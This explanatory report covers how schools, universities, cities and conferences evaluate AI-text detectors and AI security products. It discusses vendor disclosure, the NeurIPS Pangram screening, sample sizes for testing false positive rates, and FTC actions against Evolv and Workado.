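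The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* advises school districts to review a tool's results as well as its technology and security, and to plan how they will measure those results after 90 days or a semester. The results are mainly students' learning and engagement. A district evaluating a detector would also have to count the honest students it flagged.

### What vendors disclosed when governments asked

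Buyers who ask vendors for evidence may not get it. The best study of what vendors disclose concerns the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies selling AI to the public sector. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, wrote the form. Among other things, it asks about a system's training data, how the vendor measures performance and the current results.

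In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (April 2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much information they contained, using a scale published by the Center for Democracy and Technology. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were most informative about the purpose of their products, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score there. The FTC's complaint against Workado showed that this information is useful. But 22 forms received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

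Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Vendors that gave numbers often didn't explain how they got them. One reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", so a buyer couldn't tell what cases were tested or what kinds of error occurred. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test or run a competitor's product on the same cases. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as cutting the time needed to write a report by 70% to 90%.

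The form's design partly explains these gaps. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable register, and several vendors told the researchers they saw the form as a way to reach customers. A vendor must complete it to join the coalition, but the coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete, not that they are correct or technically adequate. A vendor therefore risks little by answering vaguely, and may help its competitors by being precise. Vendors also feared that anything they wrote to a government could become public under freedom-of-information law.

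Sometimes the vendor did not have the information. Many products are built on a large model from another company, such as OpenAI, which may not tell its customers what data it used for training. This doesn't excuse a vendor for lacking performance data, because it can test its own product and count the errors without seeing inside the model.

Officials could make only limited use of the answers. The researchers, who specialize in AI evaluation, often could not tell what a vendor's claim meant, so a procurement officer had little chance of doing so. Agencies instead treated security certificates as a sign that the company was competent. Some officials found the forms useful for starting a conversation, since a vague answer shows them what to ask next. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms this way and assessing quality through audits, trials and tests.

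The study covers products such as chatbots and tools for reviewing building permits, not AI-text detectors. Turnitin, which sells a detector, has published a false positive rate and described how it measured it. Companies may also disclose more in private negotiations than on a public form. However, the vendors in the study chose to join a transparency project, so they may have been more forthcoming than most.

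### What city officials could and could not do

Johnson and colleagues studied what happens inside the buyer's organisation by interviewing 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. The sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more expertise than a typical local government or school district.

The researchers concluded that cities most often acquire AI without a formal tender. Employees could buy cheap software with a government payment card, sign up for a free service, accept a donation or join a contract that another government had already negotiated. In one city, an IT director said that his department often learned of small purchases only after colleagues had made them. Another city required central review of every acquisition, including gifts. The University of Texas at Austin closes the same loophole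 by forbidding instructors to buy detectors with a university or personal credit card. Without such a rule, even the best-designed tender does not prevent a teacher from using a free detector online.

When cities did question vendors, the companies often cited intellectual property and declined to share training data or accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. A university needs accuracy figures by group to check whether a detector treats non-native writers fairly. Vendors that did report performance had usually measured it on their own private datasets. A product with a reported accuracy of 90% may therefore be better than one with 95%, because its test cases may have been harder.

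Officials sometimes could not judge even a clear performance figure. A privacy specialist said that her department asked vendors for performance measures but had nobody who could say which values were acceptable. In another city, staff bought a chatbot without ever discussing with the vendor that it might give false information. Many of those interviewed wanted someone else to vet AI products for them, for instance through a third-party certification programme.

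Officials could stop a purchase over a vendor's bad answer only if they had the authority to do so. In a city where every AI purchase needed approval from a review, an IT director, Rebecca (a pseudonym), asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance. The vendor said the information was proprietary, and she stopped the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. So a buyer may have asked the right question, received no answer and bought the product anyway.

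Cities sometimes had to gather the evidence themselves after buying a tool. One city bought an AI system for detecting gunshots, and the vendor neither shared evaluations nor explained how to conduct one. The staff devised their own measures and monitored the system. Others thought this was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report that its product performs badly.

### Whom schools trust

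School leaders rely heavily on people they know when choosing products. In November 2025, the American research institute SRI published *Leveraging Evidence to Procure Educational Products That Work*, by Smith, Benge and colleagues, which reports on nationally representative surveys that asked school leaders about curriculum materials and teacher training bought in the previous two years. The leaders said other leaders in their district and the people who would use the product had influenced them most. Research had a moderate influence, and professional associations and conferences had the least.

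Leaders most often named teachers (51%) as being involved in evaluating products. Only 14% said their district's research staff had taken part, and 4% said outside researchers had. For the final decision, leaders most often named district curriculum directors (67%), principals (62%) and superintendents (60%).

Schools do pay some attention to evidence. About 62% of leaders said that a review of data on student outcomes had prompted them to look for supplementary materials. Teachers are also good judges of whether a textbook suits a class. But the survey did not cover detectors, for which a colleague's recommendation is weaker evidence. Teachers who have used a detector for a year know how many essays it flagged and whether its reports were easy to read, but they don't know how many flags were wrong unless they know who wrote the essays.

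Smith and colleagues list the obstacles that leaders describe: too little time, few timely and relevant studies, and weak links with researchers. Leaders also say that much of the research does not reflect the students they serve. This complaint is justified for detectors, since even the best independent tests used professional writing or admissions essays, not school coursework.

### What buyers cannot know and what they do not ask

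Some facts are unavailable to buyers. No vendor can say how well its detector will recognise an AI model that doesn't exist yet. A buyer can't inspect a company's private test set or tell from coursework how many of its students use AI. It may not even know the product's current error rate if the vendor has refused to disclose it and there is no trial.

Buyers could get other information just by asking for it. Mississippi State and OECM could have asked bidders for the false positive rate, the kind of text it applied to and who measured it, and given a poor score to those that did not answer. Turnitin had already published some of this in 2023, so the request would have been reasonable. The buyers would not have needed an expert in machine learning either, because once a university has set its policy cap, its staff can check whether a reported error rate is below it.

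Checking the answer is harder, and officials have better reasons for not doing more of it. Suppose a staff member needs two weeks to collect 300 essays of known origin and run them through a detector. At $40 an hour, this costs $3,200, which is more than half of what Shaker Heights pays GPTZero in a year but less than 1% of Broward County's three-year contract. A small district could reasonably decide that the test isn't worth the money, particularly if it uses the tool only to start conversations. Officials also benefit when a tool fits their existing systems. The British university, for example, depends on Turnitin for grading.

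Those reasons are weaker for a joint buyer. OECM negotiates for many institutions at once, partly to save them the cost of running their own tenders, and it could also split the cost of a test among them. Each institution would still have to check that the result held for its own students, but it would start with more than the vendor's word.

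## What can a buyer learn by testing a tool itself?

A buyer can learn whether a detector flags many honest writers by running a few hundred texts of known origin through it. But to support a policy cap of 0.5% on false flags, the buyer needs about 600 human-written texts with none falsely flagged, and a separate sample for each group of writers. The organisers of an AI conference ran their own tests in 2026 before rejecting any papers. The results were good evidence that many submissions were largely AI-written, but weaker evidence against any particular author.

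### How NeurIPS tested Pangram before acting

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 the track's chairs required authors to write these papers themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes, and state how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) described in a blog post how the chairs ran 969 submissions through Pangram and used the results.

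Pangram divides a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its text in flagged windows, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. In the first scan, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and investigated further.

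They first scanned, as a control, 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble many position papers. All of them predated ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher.

The chairs then compared the submissions with papers from other years and venues.

| Papers | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
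| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2026 | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Scores rose steeply in both NeurIPS tracks within a year. Researchers' own style probably didn't change that fast, so the rise more likely came from more of them writing with AI.

Next, the chairs made the windows smaller, because Pangram might flag a 300-word window for a few AI-written sentences and so exaggerate how much of a paper AI had written. With windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Part of that fall came from weaker detection. Ten position papers that ChatGPT had written for the test all scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with the 100-word windows. None did with 50-word windows, so the chairs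 settled on 100 words.

Finally, they checked which uses of AI Pangram would flag. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to test twelve kinds of AI involvement on one 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers. Ten were things an author might do, from proofreading and translation to having AI write a new passage. The other two were diagnostic tests, which added obvious chatbot phrases to human text or had AI complete between 5% and 95% of a passage. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the permissible ones. It never flagged a passage when AI had completed 20% or less of it.

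The chairs then applied these rules:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | 77 | rejected |
| 80% or more | an author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected | 79 | rejected |
| 50% or more | the author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | rejected |
| 80% to 90% | none | 123 | asked for evidence |

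The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%). For another 123 (12.7%), they asked the authors to show that they had followed the policy. About 123 papers scored 90% or more, which is higher than the number in the first row, probably because the chairs counted some of those papers under the second rule. About 300 other papers scored at least 50% and faced no action.

### What the checks established

By the rule of three, a tool that wrongly flags none of 159 papers could still have a false positive rate of nearly 2%. That rate would worry a school where few students use AI, but it matters less here because Pangram flagged so many papers. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of all 969 submissions, or about 19 papers, and all 19 were among the 178 rejections, AI would still have written much of the text in nearly nine out of ten rejected papers.

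This reasoning assumes that the control papers resemble the submissions. But the FAccT papers had already passed peer review, and some submissions may have been less polished. The chairs also report the control only for the default windows, although they based their decisions on 100-word windows. Shorter windows contain less text for Pangram to analyze, so its error rate could differ. To wrongly give a paper a score of 80% or 90%, though, Pangram would have to misclassify most of the text, which is unlikely unless something in the author's style causes errors throughout.

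The tests on ten samples provide much weaker evidence. If Pangram flags none of ten copy-edited passages, its false positive rate on such passages could still be as high as 26%. Yet the policy depended on distinguishing copy-editing from rewriting. Real authors also use other AI models and may go back and forth with them over many drafts.

It is also unclear how well the percentage score measures the amount of AI writing. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer reports mixing human and AI writing in dozens of informal trials and always getting a score of 100% human or 100% AI. The NeurIPS scores also dropped sharply with smaller windows, which suggests that the percentage depends heavily on how the software divides the text.

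The other conditions in the chairs' rules are harder to defend than the score thresholds. Under the second rule, one rejection lowered the threshold for an author's other papers. But if an author's style causes Pangram to give falsely high scores, it will probably do so in every paper, so a second high score adds little evidence. Under the third rule, a paper could be rejected at 50% if its author said they had not used AI, but only above 80% if they admitted using it. An author who truthfully declared no AI use therefore faced the strictest threshold. The chairs' best defence is that none of the 2022 papers scored as high as 50%.

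Most of the affected authors had no ordinary right of appeal. The 123 who could appeal had until 15 June 2026 to supply a version history of their paper, identifying a version from before they used AI, one from just after the most substantive AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its changes. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence, but an author who had kept no drafts would have struggled to provide any. The announcement predates the deadline, so it gives no results. Even a count of successful appeals would not give an error rate, because some authors who had followed the rules may have withdrawn their papers or lacked the records to prove they had.

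The chairs argued that authors should bear this burden. When authors submit AI-generated text, volunteer reviewers have to work out whether anyone has checked it. The chairs could not distinguish careful users of AI from careless ones, and so many submissions appeared to break the rules that the chairs could not rely on authors' declarations. They concluded that authors who use AI extensively should keep records of how they worked.

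Whether a flag justifies rejection also depends on what the institution wants to prevent. A statistics blogger, Jessica, in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 40% of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. An accurate detector flags nearly everyone in the last two groups, so about two-thirds of flagged papers come from authors who let AI do the thinking. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejection is worthwhile only when that share is above two-thirds:

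share needed = cost of a wrong rejection / (cost of a wrong rejection + cost of a wrong pass) = 2 / (2 + 1).

The decision is borderline at 40% and 20%. If the group with its own ideas grows to 25% of authors, the share falls to 62%, and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection, no matter how accurate the detector is.

NeurIPS avoided this problem by forbidding AI-written prose no matter where the ideas came from, but a university that lets students use AI to word their own arguments can't avoid it.

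### Choosing a policy cap

NeurIPS chose score thresholds and then looked for evidence that they were safe. Jabarian and Imas propose starting with the error rate instead. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* summarises their method for schools, publishers and employers. The institution first sets a policy cap, which is the largest share of human-written texts it will let the detector wrongly flag as AI. It then tests the detector on human-written texts to find the score threshold that keeps it within the cap. Finally, it checks how much AI writing the detector misses at that threshold and decides whether the tool is still useful.

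This lets a buyer compare detectors whose scores mean different things. The table shows the share of passages by Claude Opus 4 that each detector missed in Jabarian and Imas's test.

| Policy cap | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A buyer that could accept a false positive rate of 1% could have used the tested version of GPTZero, but one with a limit of 0.5% could not. At the 1% limit, GPTZero missed almost no AI-generated text. Its scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold for flagging a text from 0.1 to 0.9 left the false positive rate at about 0.7%. Getting the rate below 0.5% required a threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing.

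The top row is less reliable than the others, because 1,992 human passages are too few to test so strict a cap.

A buyer can base its cap on the false positive rate on how many false flags it can handle fairly. If a department checks 4,000 honest essays a year and has time to properly investigate 20 false flags, its cap is 20/4,000, or 0.5%. The cap should be lower if a flag leads straight to a penalty.

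### How many texts a test needs

For a cap *c*, the buyer needs a sample large enough that a detector with a true false positive rate of *c* would have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the buyer allows up to *k* false flags, the sample size is the smallest *n* for which

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *c*ⁱ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* texts from *n*. With no false flags allowed, this is the rule of three in its exact form.

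| Policy cap | Texts needed with no false flags | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |

The smallest sample is the cheapest to test, but good products often fail the test. A detector whose actual false positive rate is 0.1%, well within a 0.5% cap, has a 45% chance of flagging at least one of 598 texts and so failing. If the buyer tests 947 texts and allows one false flag, that chance falls to about 24%. With 1,258 texts and two false flags allowed, it is 13%.

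The buyer must choose a column before testing starts. If it plans for 598 texts, sees one false flag and then adds texts until it reaches 947, a bad detector gets two chances to pass. The buyer should also set the detector's threshold in advance, or choose it using one batch of texts and measure the error rate on another.

Essays from before ChatGPT are the easiest source of text certain to be human-written, but they may become less representative as students pick up habits from the AI prose they read. To address this, the buyer could include recent work written under supervision. Each essay should come from a different student. The buyer should also upload essays in the same form that teachers will, because stray headers and prompts changed some results in the study of admissions essays.

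Each group of writers needs its own sample. A university that wants to support a 0.5% cap for both native and non-native writers needs at least 598 essays from each group. If it can find only 149 essays by non-native writers and the detector flags none of them, the strictest cap it can support for that group is 2%.

The buyer also needs AI-written texts to measure what the detector misses. This sample can be smaller, because the buyer usually doesn't need to know this rate to a fraction of a percent. If the detector catches 85 of 100, its true detection rate is probably between 76% and 91%. These texts should come from the AI models students use now and include some that a person has edited. A third batch should be human essays that AI has changed only in ways the school permits, to show the school how often it would accuse students who followed its rules.

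### Testing again after an update

A buyer's test applies only to the version of the software tested. Epoch AI notes that companies can update detectors without notice. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its software had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human (Pangram, 2026). On 15 May 2026, according to its model card (Pangram, 2026), the company changed how the product divides documents of more than 450 words. Such a change could alter the results of a test like NeurIPS's even though the underlying model stayed the same.

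A larger change followed within months. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model that the company says is better at recognising light edits and mixed authorship, and reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, about 1 in 24,000. *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Pangram planned to withdraw version 3, the series NeurIPS had tested, after 30 September. A university that tested version 3 over the summer would have had to test again during the autumn term.

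Repeating a test costs much less than running it the first time because the buyer can reuse the essays, as long as the vendor has not trained on them. Collecting 600 essays would take about $6,400 of staff time, twice the earlier estimate for 300. Scanning them, at 500 words each, would cost $150 at the price The Decoder gives for Pangram 4, $0.05 per 100 words. Pangram trains on human texts that its detector has misclassified, so a buyer should get an agreement like NeurIPS's, under which the company kept none of the submissions.

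Jabarian and Imas call for routine public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators require of banks, so that institutions can reset their thresholds as detectors and AI models change.

### When the right conclusion is not to buy

The case for declining a detector is clearest when it exceeds the cap, or stays within it only by missing most AI writing. A buyer should also decline if the vendor won't permit a test or say when the model changes, because the buyer couldn't tell whether an earlier result still held.

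A small school may be unable to collect enough essays to test a detector. It then has to rely on the vendor's figures or on tests of other people's writing, though this doesn't show that the detector is bad. Such evidence may be enough for choosing which essays to read more closely, but it is too weak to justify penalties, particularly if the school has few essays by the students most at risk of a false flag.

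A school may also find that even a low error rate wouldn't make the tool useful. If students may use AI for some parts of an assignment, a flag can't show whether they used it for the parts where it was banned. And if very few students submit AI-written essays, too many of the flags may still be wrong.

### Supervised work, drafts and oral checks

Even the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a statement for reviewers who decline AI-written papers, argues that long-term solutions should not rely heavily on detecting AI prose. Schools have three main alternatives to detectors, each with drawbacks.

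The most direct option is supervised writing, which removes most of the doubt about who wrote the text. A teacher paid $40 an hour can watch 30 students write for an hour at a cost of about $1.33 per student. If students write during an existing lesson, the school pays no extra wages, but the students lose an hour of teaching. Supervision suits short pieces better than research essays and is difficult in online courses.

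*Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) draws on psychology, educational theory and classroom practice to argue that writing is how people learn to think, which is another reason to protect time for it. A detector can at best identify students after they have skipped that work.

Drafts and version histories take less time, because a teacher needs to read them only when something seems wrong. They also give an honest student a way to answer an accusation, and the NeurIPS chairs expect such records to become standard. But a student can retype a chatbot's essay and add a few false starts, so a plausible history doesn't prove that the student wrote the essay.

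In an oral check, the teacher asks students to explain and defend their work. Spending ten minutes with each of 150 students takes 25 hours and costs $1,000, or $6.67 per student for one assignment. Cal State paid 41 cents per student for a year of AI detection. Questioning a random tenth of the students would cut the average cost to 67 cents per student, and all of them would still know that the teacher might call on them.

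The machine-learning journal TMLR is about to try something similar. Its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors will have to pass an interview before their submissions receive full review. An automated system will conduct the interviews, and its designers have evaluated the questions in an experiment with human subjects. The journal introduced the requirement after finding authors who understood little of their own papers.

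An oral check tests whether a student understands an essay, which doesn't establish who wrote it. A student who had AI write the essay and then studied it carefully may pass, which is acceptable in a history course but not in one that teaches writing. The check may also fail a nervous student who wrote every word. Schools can measure how often that happens, too, by questioning students about essays they wrote under supervision and counting how many seem not to know their own work.

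## Are other AI safety products sold on claims that fail when tested?

Some are. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused two companies, one selling weapons scanners and the other an AI-text detector, of making performance claims they could not support. Both settled without admitting the allegations. The scanner company's settlement allowed 65 school customers to cancel their contracts, but 60 kept them. A third product, camera software meant to detect guns, flagged a bag of Doritos as a weapon at a Maryland school, and police handcuffed the student who had been holding it.

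### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, supplies walk-through scanners called Evolv Express to schools, hospitals and stadiums. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Software then has to tell a gun from a laptop, so that people can walk in without emptying their pockets.

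According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. Schools made up half of the company's business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

The FTC sued in November 2024, alleging that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while raising alarms over laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a seven-inch knife reportedly passed through a scanner at one school, and someone used it to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

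Like a detector, the scanner has a threshold, and the FTC's main allegation was about the resulting trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. According to Ferguson's summary, Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and at higher settings it lost much of its advantage over metal detectors because of false alarms. Evolv had advertised both good detection and few false alarms. When it introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that they might need more staff, and that the scanners would raise more false alarms and still miss some knives.

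Evolv also promoted a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If so, a school that asked for independent evidence would have received a report that the vendor had helped shape. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in which the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time.

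Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations, saying that the case was about "past marketing language" and not the system's ability to add value, and that the FTC had not challenged the core effectiveness of its technology. The scanners do find some guns, and the FTC did not claim they were useless. But it did allege that they missed guns and knives at average settings, which concerns performance as well as marketing.

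### What the New York subway pilot measured

New York City tried the scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. The police later released a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns in one-month* reported the statement and what it left out. City Limits gives the full counts for the 30 days.

| Result at 20 stations | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
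| False alarms | 118 |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |

If each knife triggered one alarm, 12 of the 130 alarms were right, a predictive value of about 9%. That is the most favourable reading, because police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry (Stars and Stripes, 2024). If all 12 were legal, no alarm led to a prohibited weapon. For guns alone, the predictive value was 0 out of 130, though by the rule of three the true figure could still be about 2%.

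The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure", according to amNewYork. The false alarms are better evidence for that view than the fact that the scanners found no guns. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, a perfect scanner would still have a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans.

The mayor's office argued that the scanners had deterred people from bringing guns, and the police noted that no shootings had occurred at the pilot stations. This is also weak evidence, because shootings are rare at any one station and the police scanned an average of only about 91 people a day, according to ArcaMax.

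The counts can't show whether the scanners would have detected a gun, because nobody knows how many guns passed through. Officers could have found out by carrying unloaded guns through the scanners. Thirty passes without a miss would have put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 10% for those guns at that setting.

The police statement also left out how long each screening took, how many officers it required and how many riders refused to be screened. In October 2024, the police said they were still evaluating the pilot and had signed no contract with Evolv. Evolv did not answer ABC News' inquiries.

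### When are many false alarms acceptable?

A university has good reason to accept a detector that misses some AI writing if it rarely flags human writing by mistake. A school screening for guns has good reason to accept more false alarms if that means missing fewer weapons. Weapons are rare, but missing one could lead to deaths, while a false alarm may lead only to a short bag search.

Searching everyone who triggers an alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of finding weapons outweighs the harm from false alarms. The same trade-off applies to rejecting papers that a detector has flagged.

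Cera and Koppelman obtained records of 145,460 scans over seven months at schools in Dorchester County, Maryland (*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action As Weapons Detection Company Hopes*). The scanners raised 33,515 alarms, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. About one alarm in 272 was correct, so the searches were worthwhile if finding one weapon justified about 271 false alarms.

If a false alarm takes one minute of a guard's time at $40 an hour, the false alarms cost about $180 for each weapon found, which many parents would consider cheap. Most of those weapons would probably never have hurt anyone, but stopping the few that would have could still justify the cost. The calculation leaves out the students' time and the price of the scanners.

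This defence works only if the scanners find most of the weapons. In Dorchester they flagged 23% of all scans. Guards who thoroughly searched a random 23% of students would find about 23% of the weapons without any scanner. The 123 weapons found could be 90% of the 137 that students brought in, or 23% of 535, and the district's counts fit either total. In the first case the scanners are about four times as effective as random searches, and in the second they add nothing.

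Guards also have to take every alarm seriously, which is harder when nearly all are false. In November 2024, an Evolv scanner at a Pittsburgh school flagged a gun, but the school failed to confiscate it.

### Which schools could cancel, and what they did

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal court approved on 5 December 2024, contains the terms of its settlement with Evolv. The company may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice.

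That right covered schools and districts that signed contracts between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. It excluded those that ran a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them in a school.

The FTC presumably excluded these customers because they had been able to judge the product for themselves. But in an ordinary pilot, a school mostly learns about false alarms and queues. Staff learn little about what the scanner misses unless they carry known weapons through it, so a district could have run a 30-day pilot and still had no evidence about the most important claim, that the scanner detects weapons.

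After the exclusions, 65 customers remained, with 237 scanners, about 4% of all those Evolv had installed. Evolv (2025) reported that five of these customers, with 24 scanners, cancelled but asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. Four of the 65 bought 10 more scanners in total.

Some districts had their own evidence for keeping the scanners. Lawrence Fernandez, the safety director of Madera Unified School District in California, told Cera and Koppelman that he had asked law enforcement professionals to walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable", and that the scanners worked. He acknowledged that small knives could get through at lighter settings. Walking through with weapons is the right kind of local test, but his account doesn't include the number of passes or the false alarm rate at the setting he used. Rio Rancho Public Schools in New Mexico said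 that its security staff regularly tested the scanners' accuracy and that the results exceeded expectations.

Other evidence from customers is harder to interpret. Prince William County, Virginia, found no guns in its first school year with the scanners, and 72% fewer other weapons than the year before. Students may have left their weapons at home, or the scanners may have missed them. In Rockford, Illinois, a district spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, and its data showed five knives found and repeated false alarms over laptops, according to NBC Chicago. The district spent more than $500,000 per knife found, though the scanners may also have deterred students from bringing weapons.

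Cera and Koppelman's article is favourable to Evolv, and an investment fund linked to its publisher, Hunterbrook Media, held Evolv shares when the article appeared. It is still useful because it reports Dorchester's many false alarms and names the officials it quotes.

### A false alarm in Baltimore County

Schools can usually resolve a scanner's false alarm at the entrance, but camera software can raise an alarm about someone anywhere on campus, and the people who respond may be armed.

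Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in security camera footage. The district signed a $2.6 million deal, according to Parker and Pryce's *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that the system has run since 2023 and covers more than 7,000 cameras.

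One evening in October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He put the empty bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers arrived minutes later, pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the bag.

The district's own staff had already rejected the alert. Particle News gives the following times from district records.

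| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags a possible gun |
| by 7:06 p.m. | District safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert |
| about 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The principal, Kate Smith, did not know the alert had been canceled when she reported it, and her report brought in the police. The Guardian, as excerpted in the AI Incident Database, reported that the AI system itself called the police. By the district's account, the software made the first mistake, staff corrected it within about two minutes, and the principal still did not know about the correction eleven minutes later.

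Omnilert expressed regret but declined to release the image. Its spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, attributed the alert to the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The company and the district both said that the system had worked as designed. That claim is defensible if the software is meant to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to people. But then the district is relying on the whole procedure, including the message telling everyone that an alert is over, and that procedure failed.

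The false alarm at Kenwood doesn't establish the software's error rate or show whether it would recognise a real gun, but the number of cameras shows why the procedure for handling alerts matters. If each of 7,000 cameras produced one false alarm every ten years, the district would have about 700 a year, or nearly two a day. If the software also caught one real gun a year, only about 1 alert in 700 would be right. A school could reasonably accept that if each false alert took a staff member a minute to dismiss, but not if each one sent armed police to a student.

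The district responded by announcing annual retraining for staff and clarifying what principals and school police officers should do about alerts after hours. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, had called for a review. He later commended the school system and the police for their response, and said that very bad events usually have "multiple failure points", according to The Baltimore Banner.

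The software was still in use on 7 November 2025, when it flagged a suspected weapon at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Police moved students to a safe location and searched the building but found no threat (*AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun shuts down*). It is unclear what has happened to the contract since.

### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado sold its detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers who wanted to know whether a text would pass as human. It offered a limited free version from at least November 2022 and an unlimited one for $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. In one advertisement, it presented false positives as a strength, claiming that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if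 it sounds robotic".

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model Workado used for an undergraduate thesis and published it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado also advertised it for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, and never tested it on marketing copy. The 98.3% figure came from the students' results on academic text.

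The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written text was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado could have seen both figures where it found the one it advertised.

The FTC's comparison of the detector with a coin toss left out how much human text it flagged, which these figures make it possible to estimate. If both came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the false positive rate was

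1 + 0.532 − 2 × 0.745 ≈ 4%.

That would be much better than a coin toss, but 4% is only an estimate, because the complaint doesn't give the mix of texts or confirm that the two figures belong together. The FTC's comparison is still fair for a marketer checking whether AI-written copy would be detected, because the tool would have missed nearly half of it.

The FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2025 and made it final in August. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which lasts 20 years, requires the company to have evidence for any claim about effectiveness. Workado must also keep its test data and any documents explaining why the data suit how customers are expected to use the product. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must report on its compliance.

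Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying that requiring Workado to have evidence for its claims was enough and that this evidence could include independent tests. The FTC's analysis of the proposed settlement had also described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include it.

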